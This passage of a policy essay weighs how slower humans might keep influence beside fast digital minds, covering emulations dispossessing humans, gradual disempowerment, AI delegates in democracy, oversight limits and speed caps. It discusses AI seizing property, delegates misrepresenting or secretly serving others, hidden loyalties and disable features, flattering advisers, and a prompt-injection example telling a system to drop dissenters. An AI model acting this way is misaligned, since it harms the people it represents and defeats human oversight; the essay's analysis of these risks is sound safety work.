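Here *q* is the chance that emulations dispossess humans in any one subjective year, *k* is the speed ratio and *T* is the number of calendar years. Suppose *q* is 0.01%, an average of one dispossession every 10,000 subjective years. Over ten calendar years, the risk is 0.1% if emulations run at human speed. If they run 1,000 times faster, they live through 10,000 subjective years and the risk is about 63%.

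| Chance per subjective year (*q*) | Risk over 10 calendar years at human speed | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows what *q* would be. One seizure in 10,000 years would be a remarkably good record by human standards, since no legal system has lasted nearly that long. The formula also depends on three assumptions that may be wrong.

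This calculation assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year. Caplan expects it to rise, because emulations would develop a separate identity and social life within a few of their own generations. If *q* started at 0.01% and doubled at the end of each calendar year, the risk would reach 63% in about three and a half years instead of ten. But each peaceful century might strengthen the habit of respecting human property. If *q* halved every 500 subjective years, the total risk would never exceed about 7%.

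The formula also treats the risk in each year as independent of the last. But the emulations' restraint might depend on something settled at the start, such as whom people chose to copy. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the emulations would never rob humans, and a 1% chance that they are a dangerous kind, with a 1% risk of doing so each year. The risk in the first year is again 0.01%, but over 10,000 subjective years it rises only to 1%, because most of the uncertainty is about which kind people have created. If they have created the dangerous kind, the emulations' speed would bring the robbery forward to within months.

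The third assumption is that risk grows with subjective time. Plotting and persuading take thought, so fast minds would do more of both in a calendar year. Wars, shortages and new technologies might also trigger a seizure of property, and many of these would occur at a rate set by calendar time. Hanson noted in a 2012 talk that very fast minds would live in a subjectively stable world. At 1,000 times human speed, an economy that doubled every month would take 83 subjective years to double, compared with about 15 years today. If the risk to property comes from upheaval, each subjective year might be safer than one of our years.

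This weakens Caplan's conclusion but does not remove the problem. Even if only a tenth of the original 0.01% grows with subjective time and the rest with calendar time, the risk over ten calendar years at 1,000 times human speed would be nearly 10%, almost a hundred times the risk at human speed.

In his direct answer to Caplan, Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He wrote that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that the age of emulations might last only a year or two, with little he could say about what came after. Over two calendar years, the formula gives a risk of 18% at 1,000 times human speed. Caplan replied by asking whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why.

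In *Chalmers Reply #2*, part of his exchange with David Chalmers, Hanson proposed that older generations make restraint last by paying younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. A reader objected that property is a social convention. Contracts could give emulations more reason to keep their promises, but emulations would also run the courts that enforced those contracts.

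### When states and firms stop needing people

Humans might lose the protection of law and property without any revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and shop, and partly because these institutions need human work. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, firms would have less reason to attract workers, and many households would have less to spend.

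States depend on taxes from their people's earnings, so they benefit from educating them. They also need soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can delay carrying out an unjust order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped bring about public education and wider voting rights. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used machines as police would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue but have less influence on what the government does.

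Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use early, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, but this doesn't fit Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to provide jobs and public services while allowing little political opposition. Their citizens are closer to being marginalised but not dispossessed. Norway was already a democracy with broad taxation when it found oil, and has remained one, so the institutions a state starts with also matter.

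Redistribution would replace lost wages but make people dependent on the state. If a government treated them badly, they could not strike as workers can, because they would have no labour to withhold. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor used a veto to cut the payment by about half, though Alaskans could still vote him out.

Living on shares would not fully protect slower humans. A government can take someone's shares in a data centre and the computers will keep running, whereas a surgeon who loses her whole salary will stop operating, so the government gains nothing. Hanson's wealthy retirees would therefore be easier to rob than workers, unless the seizure frightened other investors.

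Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could result from ordinary market prices. If AI companies earned enough from land and electricity to outbid farmers and households, people might be unable to afford food and heating even while entertainment cost almost nothing.

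### How much leverage people would need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, formalises a version of this argument with a simple bargaining model. Humans and an AI population divide a fixed stock of resources, and AI makes those resources *s* times as productive in human hands. Humans then need only 1/*s* of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, or a tenth if AI makes resources ten times as productive.

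An AI that did not care about humans might leave them that tenth either because it depended on their work or because they could damage it. In the model, dependence alone is enough only if the AI would lose more than a tenth of its potential output without humans. If it needs nothing from them, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of that output. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable, so humans would eventually have to rely on its caring about them.

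Hanson's legal argument gives humans another source of leverage. If robbing humans damaged trust in all property, it would harm the emulations too, without humans having to do anything. Whether this protects humans depends on whether the harm to emulations would exceed their gains. Mohseni's main model treats the AI population as a single party and does not include this kind of internal dispute. It shows why the loss to emulations would have to be large, and they could reduce that loss by writing a law that applied only to biological humans.

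Humans would also face the same problem as a country whose rival leads in fast minds, because the stronger side's promises become less credible as its power grows. If growth were fast, an agreement that suited both sides in January could seem far too generous to the weaker side by June, at least in the stronger side's view.

### Critics of gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out much of what societies do when they feel threatened. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence, but little that would slow it. Jedlička expects political movements, conflict and differences between countries to change the course of AI. People would react to what they thought was coming, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause a run on it. The greatest upheaval might come from people expecting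 very powerful AI before anyone had built it.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline. People already resist. Local campaigns, for example, have stopped data centres in America. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that competition between firms and states would put those who resist at a disadvantage, and that automated surveillance and policing would make protest less effective. Who is right may depend on timing, because a general strike is a powerful threat while people still run the power stations but would lose its force once machines run them.

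Other critics think existing political rights would be enough to protect humans. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of company through which AI agents could hold assets, responds to the worry about disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote for representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would accept that people might keep those powers in law, but they worry that a government that no longer needed its citizens, and whose officials could not understand its systems, might not have to act on their votes.

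Some economists doubt that humans would stop being needed. Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expects smart machines always to complement some human work. A doctor might become mainly a friend and motivator to wealthy patients. This could keep many people employed, but personal servants have rarely had much influence over the state. Mohseni reports Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. That is plausible if the AI wants nothing they own, but less so if it wants their land and electricity.

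### What speed adds to cheap labour

Most of the gradual disempowerment of humans would happen even if machines were no faster than people. If AI workers thought at human speed but cost a tenth as much, firms would still replace their staff, and the state would still lose its human taxpayers, soldiers and officials. But legislators would have more time to respond and could follow what their machines were doing.

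If machines thought 1,000 times faster than people but cost as much as a human for the same amount of thinking, employers would use them for urgent work and keep people for much of the rest. Wages and income tax would survive, so states would still need their citizens. But the machines could rewrite a contract or organise a political campaign in less than an hour, and Caplan's formula would apply to them in full.

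Speed's main effect is therefore to shorten the time people have to notice and resist a loss, while cheap substitutes for people take away what they could threaten to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues note that speed can make oversight harder, as when financial markets move too quickly for people to take part. They also fear that faster cultural change would leave societies less time to learn to resist harmful ideas. The two effects reinforce each other, because people who lose their leverage slowly have a chance to secure legal protection while they still have some, and a faster loss leaves them less time to do so.

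### Pensioners, minorities and landowners

Pensioners are the best precedent for Hanson's argument. Rich democracies have paid them for generations, and their votes make large cuts dangerous for any government. But this protection has sometimes failed. Argentina nationalised its private pension funds in 2008. In Germany, the hyperinflation of 1923 destroyed the savings of people who lived on government bonds, even though they kept their legal right to the payments.

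Small minorities that once ruled have also kept rights and institutions after losing power. Swedish speakers dominated Finland's government, universities and trade in the nineteenth century, although they made up about an eighth of its people. The Finnish-speaking majority gained power in the early twentieth century, and the constitution of 1919 made Swedish a national language alongside Finnish. Swedish speakers are now about 5% of the population, and still have their own schools and a party that often sits in government. They shared courts and a church with the majority, and many families included speakers of both languages.

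Across the Gulf of Finland, a similar minority lost its land. Germans made up less than 2% of Estonia's population, but German-speaking nobles owned about half of the farmland. The majority badly wanted this land, and in 1919 the new Estonian state, which had recently fought a force that included Baltic Germans, took nearly all the large estates. It later paid compensation worth a small fraction of their value. Yet in 1925 it gave Germans and other minorities the right to run their own schools and cultural institutions, which required little of the majority.

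The Cherokee, an Indigenous people of the American south-east, show how little protection a legal right may give. By 1830 they had a written constitution, a newspaper and many farms. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 soldiers began driving about 16,000 Cherokee west, of whom perhaps 4,000 died. Most settlers didn't fear for their own property, because taking Cherokee land gave them new titles and left their existing ones intact.

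Ordinary property law later did similar damage. From 1887, Congress divided many reservations into private plots, which owners could eventually sell or lose for unpaid taxes, and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Indigenous land in the United States fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Kulveit and colleagues cite today's Indigenous cultures in North America as an example of relative disempowerment, because these cultures have flourishing art and traditions but little influence over the states around them.

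None of these peoples faced neighbours who thought faster than they did. The cases are better evidence of when a stronger group robs a weaker one than of how often, so we cannot use them to set a value for *q*.

### What would make protection more likely

A shared legal system protects the weaker group only if its property is hard to separate from everyone else's. Settlers could take Cherokee land because it was held under separate titles and lay across a border. Humans would be safer owning shares in the same funds as emulations than living on human-only pensions that a single law could abolish.

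Trained AI systems would also need something to lose. They currently own nothing, so they would lose little if property law collapsed. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue would make them less likely to attack humans. Mohseni notes that Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans. Shared law would help protect humans from those systems only if the systems needed it to deal with one another.

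For law and property to protect slower humans, power would have to stay divided, because a single ruler or a closely united bloc of copies could take humans' property without fearing that anyone would take its own. Humans would also do better if they secured broad ownership and constitutional guarantees while states still needed their work. A smaller speed gap would help too, since digital minds would experience fewer subjective years in a human lifetime.

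Owning more of the economy would give humans more influence, but it would also give emulations more to gain by taking their property. If the economy grew a thousandfold, giving every human today's average income would take only 0.1% of its output. Emulations might not think it worth damaging their own laws to save so little. But if humans still owned 90% of everything, as Caplan imagines, they would be in the position of Estonia's landowners, and a much larger and faster population could quickly vote to take their wealth.

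## Keeping up through fast delegates

Slower humans might keep their influence through delegates, which are fast digital minds that act for them. People would choose the aims, and their delegates would study the options, bargain with other delegates, draft laws and perhaps vote on them. A delegate could be an emulation of a trusted person, but nearly all practical work so far uses AI systems.

People who delegate give up direct control over most decisions, but they may keep control in another sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a woman who tells a lawyer to sell her house controls the sale, although she doesn't write the contract. She must be able to change her mind, and the lawyer must monitor the sale, respond to what happens, have enough skill and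 time to deal with obstacles, and have aims close enough to hers. Fast delegates would have plenty of skill and time, but it is less clear whether people could change their instructions in time or whether the delegates' aims would fit theirs.

### From opinions to decisions

Delegation takes five steps. A delegate finds out what people want, works out what this implies for a new question, and makes or negotiates a decision. It then reports back, and the people correct it if necessary.

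Proposals differ in how much they would delegate to AI. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each bill according to its owner's preferences. In *How AI Will Change Democracy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier imagines millions of personal AIs debating policy and reaching a consensus. He also describes a law on water meters that Porto Alegre, Brazil, enacted in November 2023. ChatGPT had written it, but the councillor who submitted it told nobody, and his colleagues passed it unchanged.

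Language models can predict some political preferences. During Brazil's 2022 election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies, taken from 67 in the programmes of the two main presidential candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained six models on part of this data and tested them on the rest. The models' predictions were generally more accurate than a rule that assumed left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. A delegate built on such a model could therefore represent a voter who likes only parts of her party's programme.

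Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, go on to combine many people's opinions. An ordinary vote needs a fixed list of options, but a language model can write new ones. Their method uses a model for two tasks. It predicts how well a statement would express a particular person's view, as a score, and it writes statements that suit a group *S*:

choose the statement that maximises the *r*-th highest score among the members of *S*

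If *r* is 1, the statement may suit one person perfectly and annoy everyone else, but if *r* is the size of the group, the model searches for a statement that even the least satisfied member can accept.

Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, so that each stands for 20. The method ranks each statement's scores from highest to lowest, picks the statement whose 20th score is highest, and assigns it to the 20 people it suits best. It then repeats this with the remaining 80 people until everyone has a statement. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model did both tasks perfectly, the result would protect minorities, because no group of 20 could all score some other statement above a certain level while all scoring their assigned statements below it. A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the guarantees to models that do the tasks only approximately.

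Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 US residents and condensed the answers into five statements. They then recruited 100 new people and matched 20 to each statement. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is impressive on such a divisive subject, but the five statements describe a disagreement, and a legislature still has to settle on one law.

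Other researchers have used AI to find a single statement to represent a group. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, describe a study in which people preferred consensus statements written by a language model to those written by humans. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, compared ten ways of producing one statement. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving a policymaker something to act on.

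### A trial of all five steps

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. Without asking her, it then joins debates on topics it seems to know enough about, submits an opinion in her name and ranks the statements agents have proposed. A voting rule picks the winning statement. Once a week, she receives an email about the recent action by her agent that another AI system judged most likely to misrepresent her. She can change the opinion, the ranking or the notes, and the site recalculates the result. By May 2026, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 debates.

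Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes alone than when they first interviewed their users about the topic. The average similarity between opinions in the same debate was 0.745 without interviews and 0.649 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from notes alone began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

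Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and an opinion that resembles others can still be accurate. But Low and colleagues suggest that the model's own view of a subject may be replacing what the agent knows about its user. If they are right, users lose influence when agents act without asking them, which is what makes delegation fast.

### One hour for every century of work

The weekly email covers only one action because people have little time to check what their agents do. The shortage of time would be far worse for a parliament with many fast delegates. Suppose that 500 legislators employ a million delegates, which run nonstop at 50 times human speed, and that each legislator spends 1,000 hours a year reviewing their work:

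delegates' work = 1,000,000 × 8,760 hours × 50 = 438 billion subjective hours a year

legislators' review = 500 × 1,000 hours = 500,000 hours a year

The legislators could spend one hour reviewing every 876,000 subjective hours of the delegates' work, or a century of thinking without sleep. Even if the delegates ran at human speed, each hour of review would have to cover two years of nonstop work, so the number of delegates adds more to the problem than their speed does.

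Random sampling would let legislators oversee their delegates better than the ratio suggests, because its accuracy depends on how many decisions they check and hardly at all on how many the delegates make. If the legislators checked 1,000 random decisions and found 30 bad ones, they could be fairly sure that the true rate was between 2% and 4%, whether the delegates had made a million decisions or a trillion. If they spent all 500,000 hours checking one decision an hour, they would have a 95% chance of finding an example of any given type of mistake that occurred at least once in about 170,000 decisions. But they would probably miss a single disastrous decision, because if each decision took a delegate one subjective hour, they would have only a one in 876,000 chance of checking it.

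Summaries could point legislators to the decisions that matter most. But if delegates at each level condensed ten reports into one, it would take six levels to reduce a million reports to one. If each level had a 95% chance of passing on an important warning, the warning would reach the top only 74% of the time.

Legislators could also give the opposition its own delegates to look for faults in the government's delegates. If two rival delegates each missed 10% of faults independently, both would miss only 1% of faults. But if half of each delegate's misses came from a shared blind spot, both would miss more than 5%. Rivals from different developers might well share blind spots. Habermolt lets users connect agents that run on other models, and these agents' opinions were as similar to each other as the opinions of the site's own agents.

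Even with better checking, correcting a fault would still take time. If legislators took a month to find one and agree on a correction, delegates running at 50 times human speed would work for more than four subjective years in the meantime. This delay would create a control gap between people and their own delegates. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring human approval before delegates did anything irreversible, though this would give up some of the speed.

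### Delegates that serve someone else

Delegates may also serve aims that their users don't share. Schneier points out that people usually don't own the AI systems they use, and he expects surveillance and advertising to become the business model. He also warns of "micro-legislation", the smallest change to a law that makes a difference to someone, such as one word or a punctuation mark. AI systems would be good at inserting such changes into long bills, where busy legislators might not notice them.

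Outsiders can also interfere through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a text that an AI system will read. For example, a comment on a draft law might tell the system to leave out everyone who disagrees. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on systems that write consensus statements, using data from a 2023 British experiment, and found that reasoning made the systems harder to manipulate. Negotiations would give attackers a stronger motive. Schneier expects that two countries using AI in trade talks would each try to hack the other's system.

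Even a loyal delegate has to choose between what people ask for and what is good for them. Researchers usually judge AI representatives by how accurately they reproduce people's stated preferences. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) argues that researchers should also consider trustees, which would act in people's interests even against their immediate wishes. A trustee might do better on a technical question that voters had misunderstood. But voters would struggle to tell a wise trustee from a disloyal one, because both would sometimes ignore their instructions.

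Delegates might also represent some groups less well than others. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes AI proxies for shareholders. It cites evidence that language models can predict the answers of majorities better than those of minorities, and can caricature the groups they imitate. Giving the models more information about each person reduces this bias.

A common test of representation could fail to detect a delegate that misrepresents someone. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes training models to criticise draft statements as particular people would. According to Low and colleagues, its standard for a good representative is that the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with the person present. In a simple majority vote, a delegate could meet this standard while misrepresenting a member of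 a permanent minority every time, because her side would lose either way.

### Old preferences and new questions

Fast progress would raise questions that people had not thought about when they told their delegates what they wanted. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a year-old survey could be as out of date as a ten-year-old survey is today. The Brazilian trial doesn't show how well delegates would handle new questions, because its test questions came from the same 67 policies as its training data.

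*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to generative social choice. It accepts that a regulator could respond faster by guessing what the population would approve, but argues that representatives who extrapolate from old preferences lack accountability, and that the method assumes preferences stay the same when circumstances change.

Their alternative is to record the reasons behind people's preferences in what they call "thick models of value". Suppose two people oppose a new data centre, one because of the noise and the other because she thinks AI companies already have too much power. They would give a pollster the same answer. If the company offered a quieter design, a delegate that knew their reasons could see that the first might agree and the second would not.

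Edelman and colleagues tested one such approach, called Moral Graph Elicitation. Participants considered how ChatGPT should respond in difficult cases, such as when a Christian girl is thinking about having an abortion. An AI interviewer asked them what they would take into account in making the choice. Some who had first wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in a given situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph to find the values that the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value had not been chosen.

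This is encouraging, because people who lose a political argument need a reason to accept the outcome. But people may think a process is fair and still disagree with what a delegate later does with the result. Researchers could test for such disagreement by having delegates predict in January how people would judge issues that first came up in June. If the predictions were good, voters might let delegates settle minor matters alone. Edelman and colleagues leave open how delegates could remain legitimate when they act too fast for humans to oversee them in real time.

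### Decisions that people cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that "algocracy", or government by algorithm, threatens political legitimacy even when it produces good decisions. He thinks people should be able to take part in the decisions that bind them and understand the reasons for them. Schneier imagines an AI system that recognises dangerous driving better than humans but can't explain its criteria. Legislators could define reckless driving as whatever the system identifies, and drivers would have to obey a law no human understood.

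Voters who instruct their own delegates take part in decisions, which answers the half of Danaher's objection about participation but not the half about understanding. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have a roughly equal understanding. He imagines an AI authority far more capable than any human institution but with a limited mandate, and tests it against six requirements. It should be legitimate, be accountable, be open to correction, leave people free from domination, stay within its mandate and not cause a total collapse if it fails.

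Rost concludes that even if this authority meant well, it would fail four of the six because of the gap in ability itself. Better design might solve two of these problems. Several AI systems could check each other so that one failure would not be catastrophic, and independent reviewers could enforce the mandate's limits. He thinks the other two, legitimacy and freedom from domination, would need new political theory, because citizens can't assess reasons they can't understand or effectively contest an authority that outperforms them at everything.

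One could object that Rost takes his requirements from democratic theory, so an authority that no human understands was bound to fail them. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same requirements, which shows that not every unelected expert fails them.

Fast delegates may differ from Rost's imaginary authority, however. He distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because she and the judge think in similar ways. An emulation of that judge would be just as understandable, however fast it ran. Humans could follow any one of its decisions but would not have time for all of them. A right to demand a full explanation of any decision would therefore meet much of Danaher's objection to delegates that are fast but not much cleverer than people.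 It would help less with the trade talks Schneier imagines, where two AI systems bargain over thousands of variables at once.

### Slow people who direct expert agents

People already direct agents who are faster or know more than they do. Legislators oversee central banks, although few of them could set an interest rate. They give the bank a limited task, question its leaders in public and can replace them. Rost points out that these checks work separately, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee. But all these checks depend on legislators being able to judge the bank's performance with help from their own economists. Otherwise, more testimony wouldn't help, and legislators wouldn't know when to dismiss anyone.

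This suggests giving delegates tasks whose results people can measure soon and without the delegates' help. Controlling inflation is a good example, because statisticians outside the central bank can measure inflation every month. It is much harder to judge whether a delegate has negotiated a good treaty, since nobody sees the treaty a better negotiator would have got. Rost also warns that a far more capable agent could influence the measures by which people judge it.

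Delegates might also take on more and more tasks without anyone breaking a rule. If they did one job well, legislators would have good reason to give them another. Each decision to delegate would be democratic, but the legislators could end up with little left to decide.

A time limit could help prevent this. The Roman Republic sometimes gave a dictator full powers for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, ended a military crisis and resigned within 16 days. Rost explains that the system worked as long as dictators belonged to a community that expected them to step down and could punish them if they didn't. A delegate running at 50 times human speed would have 25 subjective years in a six-month term, so its term would have to be much shorter.

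### Decisions that cannot wait for better advisers

If later AI advisers will be wiser than today's, people could leave some problems for them to solve. In their paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this sometimes makes sense. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, there is less reason to spend more on manual searches now. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late in a period of very fast progress.

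But other problems will arise before the advisers are good enough to help. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Better advisers would come too late to restore the balance of power, because the group would control them.

Some opportunities will also close early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last major space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. New institutions take years to negotiate, and people need years to learn enough to use expert advice well. Politicians and company heads keep their posts for years, so those in office when fast delegates arrive may have been chosen long before.

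Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because the winner would have little reason to make them. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. They could therefore agree in advance that whoever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits.

Governments can sometimes postpone a problem until better advice is available. For example, they could agree not to send missions to settle other solar systems until they have worked out who should own what. They can also prepare to use good advice when it comes. Forethought reported in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. Better access might not be enough, since politicians often choose advisers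 for their loyalty and could prefer an AI system that flatters them.

### When only one side has fast delegates

Delegates would do little for slower humans whose rivals had many more of them. Suppose that a ministry's delegates write 1,000 regulations a day, and the legislature has no delegates. If its 500 members each spent 1,000 hours a year reading regulations, they would have about 82 minutes between them for each one. If ten members had to read every regulation, each would have about eight minutes. They could legally reject any regulation but would seldom know which ones to reject.

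A company could gain the same advantage over the public. Edelman and colleagues describe an example in which a powerful firm's AI system obtains permits for a construction project and displaces large numbers of people before they can respond democratically.

Rose Hadshar, another Forethought researcher, discussed this kind of inequality with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. She said that today's checks and balances developed over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and that they might not restrain a small group with an AI workforce so large that it didn't need other people's cooperation.

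Hadshar thinks such a group would be more likely to use propaganda and strategic deals than robot armies. In one of her scenarios, the United States still holds elections, but political parties use biased AI systems to choose their candidates. The candidates compete by promising larger state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile a few people decide foreign policy and what the country invests in.

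Fast change has tended to move power from parliaments to ministers, but giving legislatures delegates could shift it the other way. Schneier notes that laws tend to be general and leave the details to government agencies. With AI to help them, legislators could propose and vote on the details themselves, which would take power from the executive. It may therefore matter a great deal whether parliaments or ministers get good delegates first.

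Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. That would help them check each other, unless they all relied on one supplier that favoured a particular side. Auditors could test the systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or organisation. But Hadshar points out that some safeguards only shift power from one group to another. An audit might stop a company from using its AI to seize power, but it could also remove a hidden feature the company had added to disable the system if the government tried to do the same.

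Equal access for citizens would be harder to arrange. A state could give everyone the same voting agent, as Lavi proposes, but wealthy people could still buy faster delegates for everything else, such as negotiations. Ordinary people's main advantage would be their numbers, and Hadshar hopes AI tools could make it much easier for a majority to organise.

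## Limiting the speed of fast minds

Governments could limit fast minds to a pace that humans can follow, instead of giving humans fast delegates. Financial regulators have already tried this with trading programs, which have been faster than human traders for about two decades, so there is some evidence about the effects of speed limits.

### Five seconds in May 2010

High-frequency trading firms use computers to place and cancel orders within thousandths of a second. According to Sandberg, delays in share trading fell from about a second around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. By some estimates, a one-millisecond head start is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Fast trading made it easier for other investors to buy and sell at a fair price, so regulators had good reason not to ban it.

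On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators who investigated, the program matched its sales to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and then sold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down more than 9% on the day, and over half of that fall had come within a few minutes.

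An automatic rule stopped the fall in futures by halting trading on the Chicago exchange for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed. Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was happening, but the pause broke the cycle of selling and gave buyers a chance to return.

The halt covered only futures. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes as firms switched off their programs. Some shares in large companies sold for one cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A separate rule for halting the whole stock market was not triggered because it required a fall of at least 10%.

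Sandberg warns about this weakness. Circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading automatically, stop only the events their designers described in advance, so they can create a false sense of security. Their triggers can be too sensitive and cause false alarms, or too narrow and miss real dangers. They may also track the wrong measures, because prices and volumes can look normal while shares that used to move independently start to move together. That change may be an early sign of trouble across the whole market.

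### What later limits achieved

After the crash, American regulators set price bands for individual shares and lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to 7%. The bands caused nearly 1,300 halts on one day in August 2015. Many were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when they could not trade everything in it.

The market-wide breaker worked as designed on four days in March 2020, stopping trading for 15 minutes each time. On three of those days, the market still closed below the level at which trading had stopped. Investors were selling because of the pandemic, and a short pause gave them no reason to change their minds. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016. Many investors there seem to have rushed to sell before it could halt trading, and the authorities abandoned it within a week.

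Other rules delay orders all the time. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre about 60 kilometres long, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This gives the exchange time to update its own prices before fast traders can exploit old ones. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied races to exploit old prices on the London Stock Exchange and found that the winner was typically ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about a fifth of trading, and eliminating them would have cut investors' trading costs by about 17%.

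The effects of a delay depend heavily on its details. In 2015 a Toronto exchange delayed most orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted some of the traders who posted prices. Researchers found that the exempt traders profited, while costs rose for investors elsewhere in the Canadian market.

These delays made competition between machines less wasteful, but none of them put human traders back in charge, since even three milliseconds is far too short for a person to notice. Only the longer halts gave people time to think. Exchanges could impose those halts because all the trading passed through computers they controlled, but nobody has that kind of control over digital minds in general.

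### Five limits for digital minds

Governments could limit how much computing power anyone uses, how fast each digital mind runs, how soon it may do something irreversible, which decisions it may make, or how quickly developers build better minds.

| Limit | What officials must measure | Who could check | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | Number of advanced chips and how heavily owners use them | Chip makers and data-centre inspectors | More minds, or a more capable one |
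| Cap on running speed | Steps each mind completes per second | Inspectors with access to the software | More time to think than its opponents |
| Waiting period before irreversible acts | Time between notice and act | Courts, banks and registries | A result that others cannot undo |
| Decisions reserved for humans | Whether a person understood the decision and could refuse | Auditors with access to records and staff | The time that a real review takes |
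| Slower AI development | What unreleased models can do and who uses them | Evaluators inside the company | A lead in building the next model |

A cap on computing power is probably the easiest limit to check, because few factories can make the most advanced chips and large data centres use a lot of electricity. But the cap would become less effective as algorithms improved. At the recent rate of improvement, a developer under a fixed cap could do about three times as much after one year and 27 times as much after three. To hold AI's abilities steady, regulators would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year.

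A cap on hardware would limit total computing power but not the speed of any one emulation, because an owner could put all the permitted hardware into one very fast emulation. A cap on running speed would prevent this but would let the owner make as many copies as the hardware allowed. A government worried about both speed and numbers would need both caps. Enforcing the speed cap would also take the intrusive monitoring that Hanson expected speed-weighted voting to require. One hour of secret running at 1,000 times human speed would give a negotiator about six subjective weeks to prepare. A speed cap would restrict an emulation's life as well as its influence, because the emulation would have less subjective time before any given date.

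Officials could enforce a waiting period without knowing how fast anyone thinks. A land registry could refuse to record any large sale until 30 days after the buyer announced it, much as the stock exchange IEX delays every incoming order. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would have 82 subjective years to plan its next step, but its human neighbours would at least have a month to object. The rule works only where a person or institution can block the act, so it would not stop a cyberattack, which needs no one's approval. Even in the land registry's case, a buyer might avoid the wait by splitting one large purchase into hundreds of small ones below the threshold.

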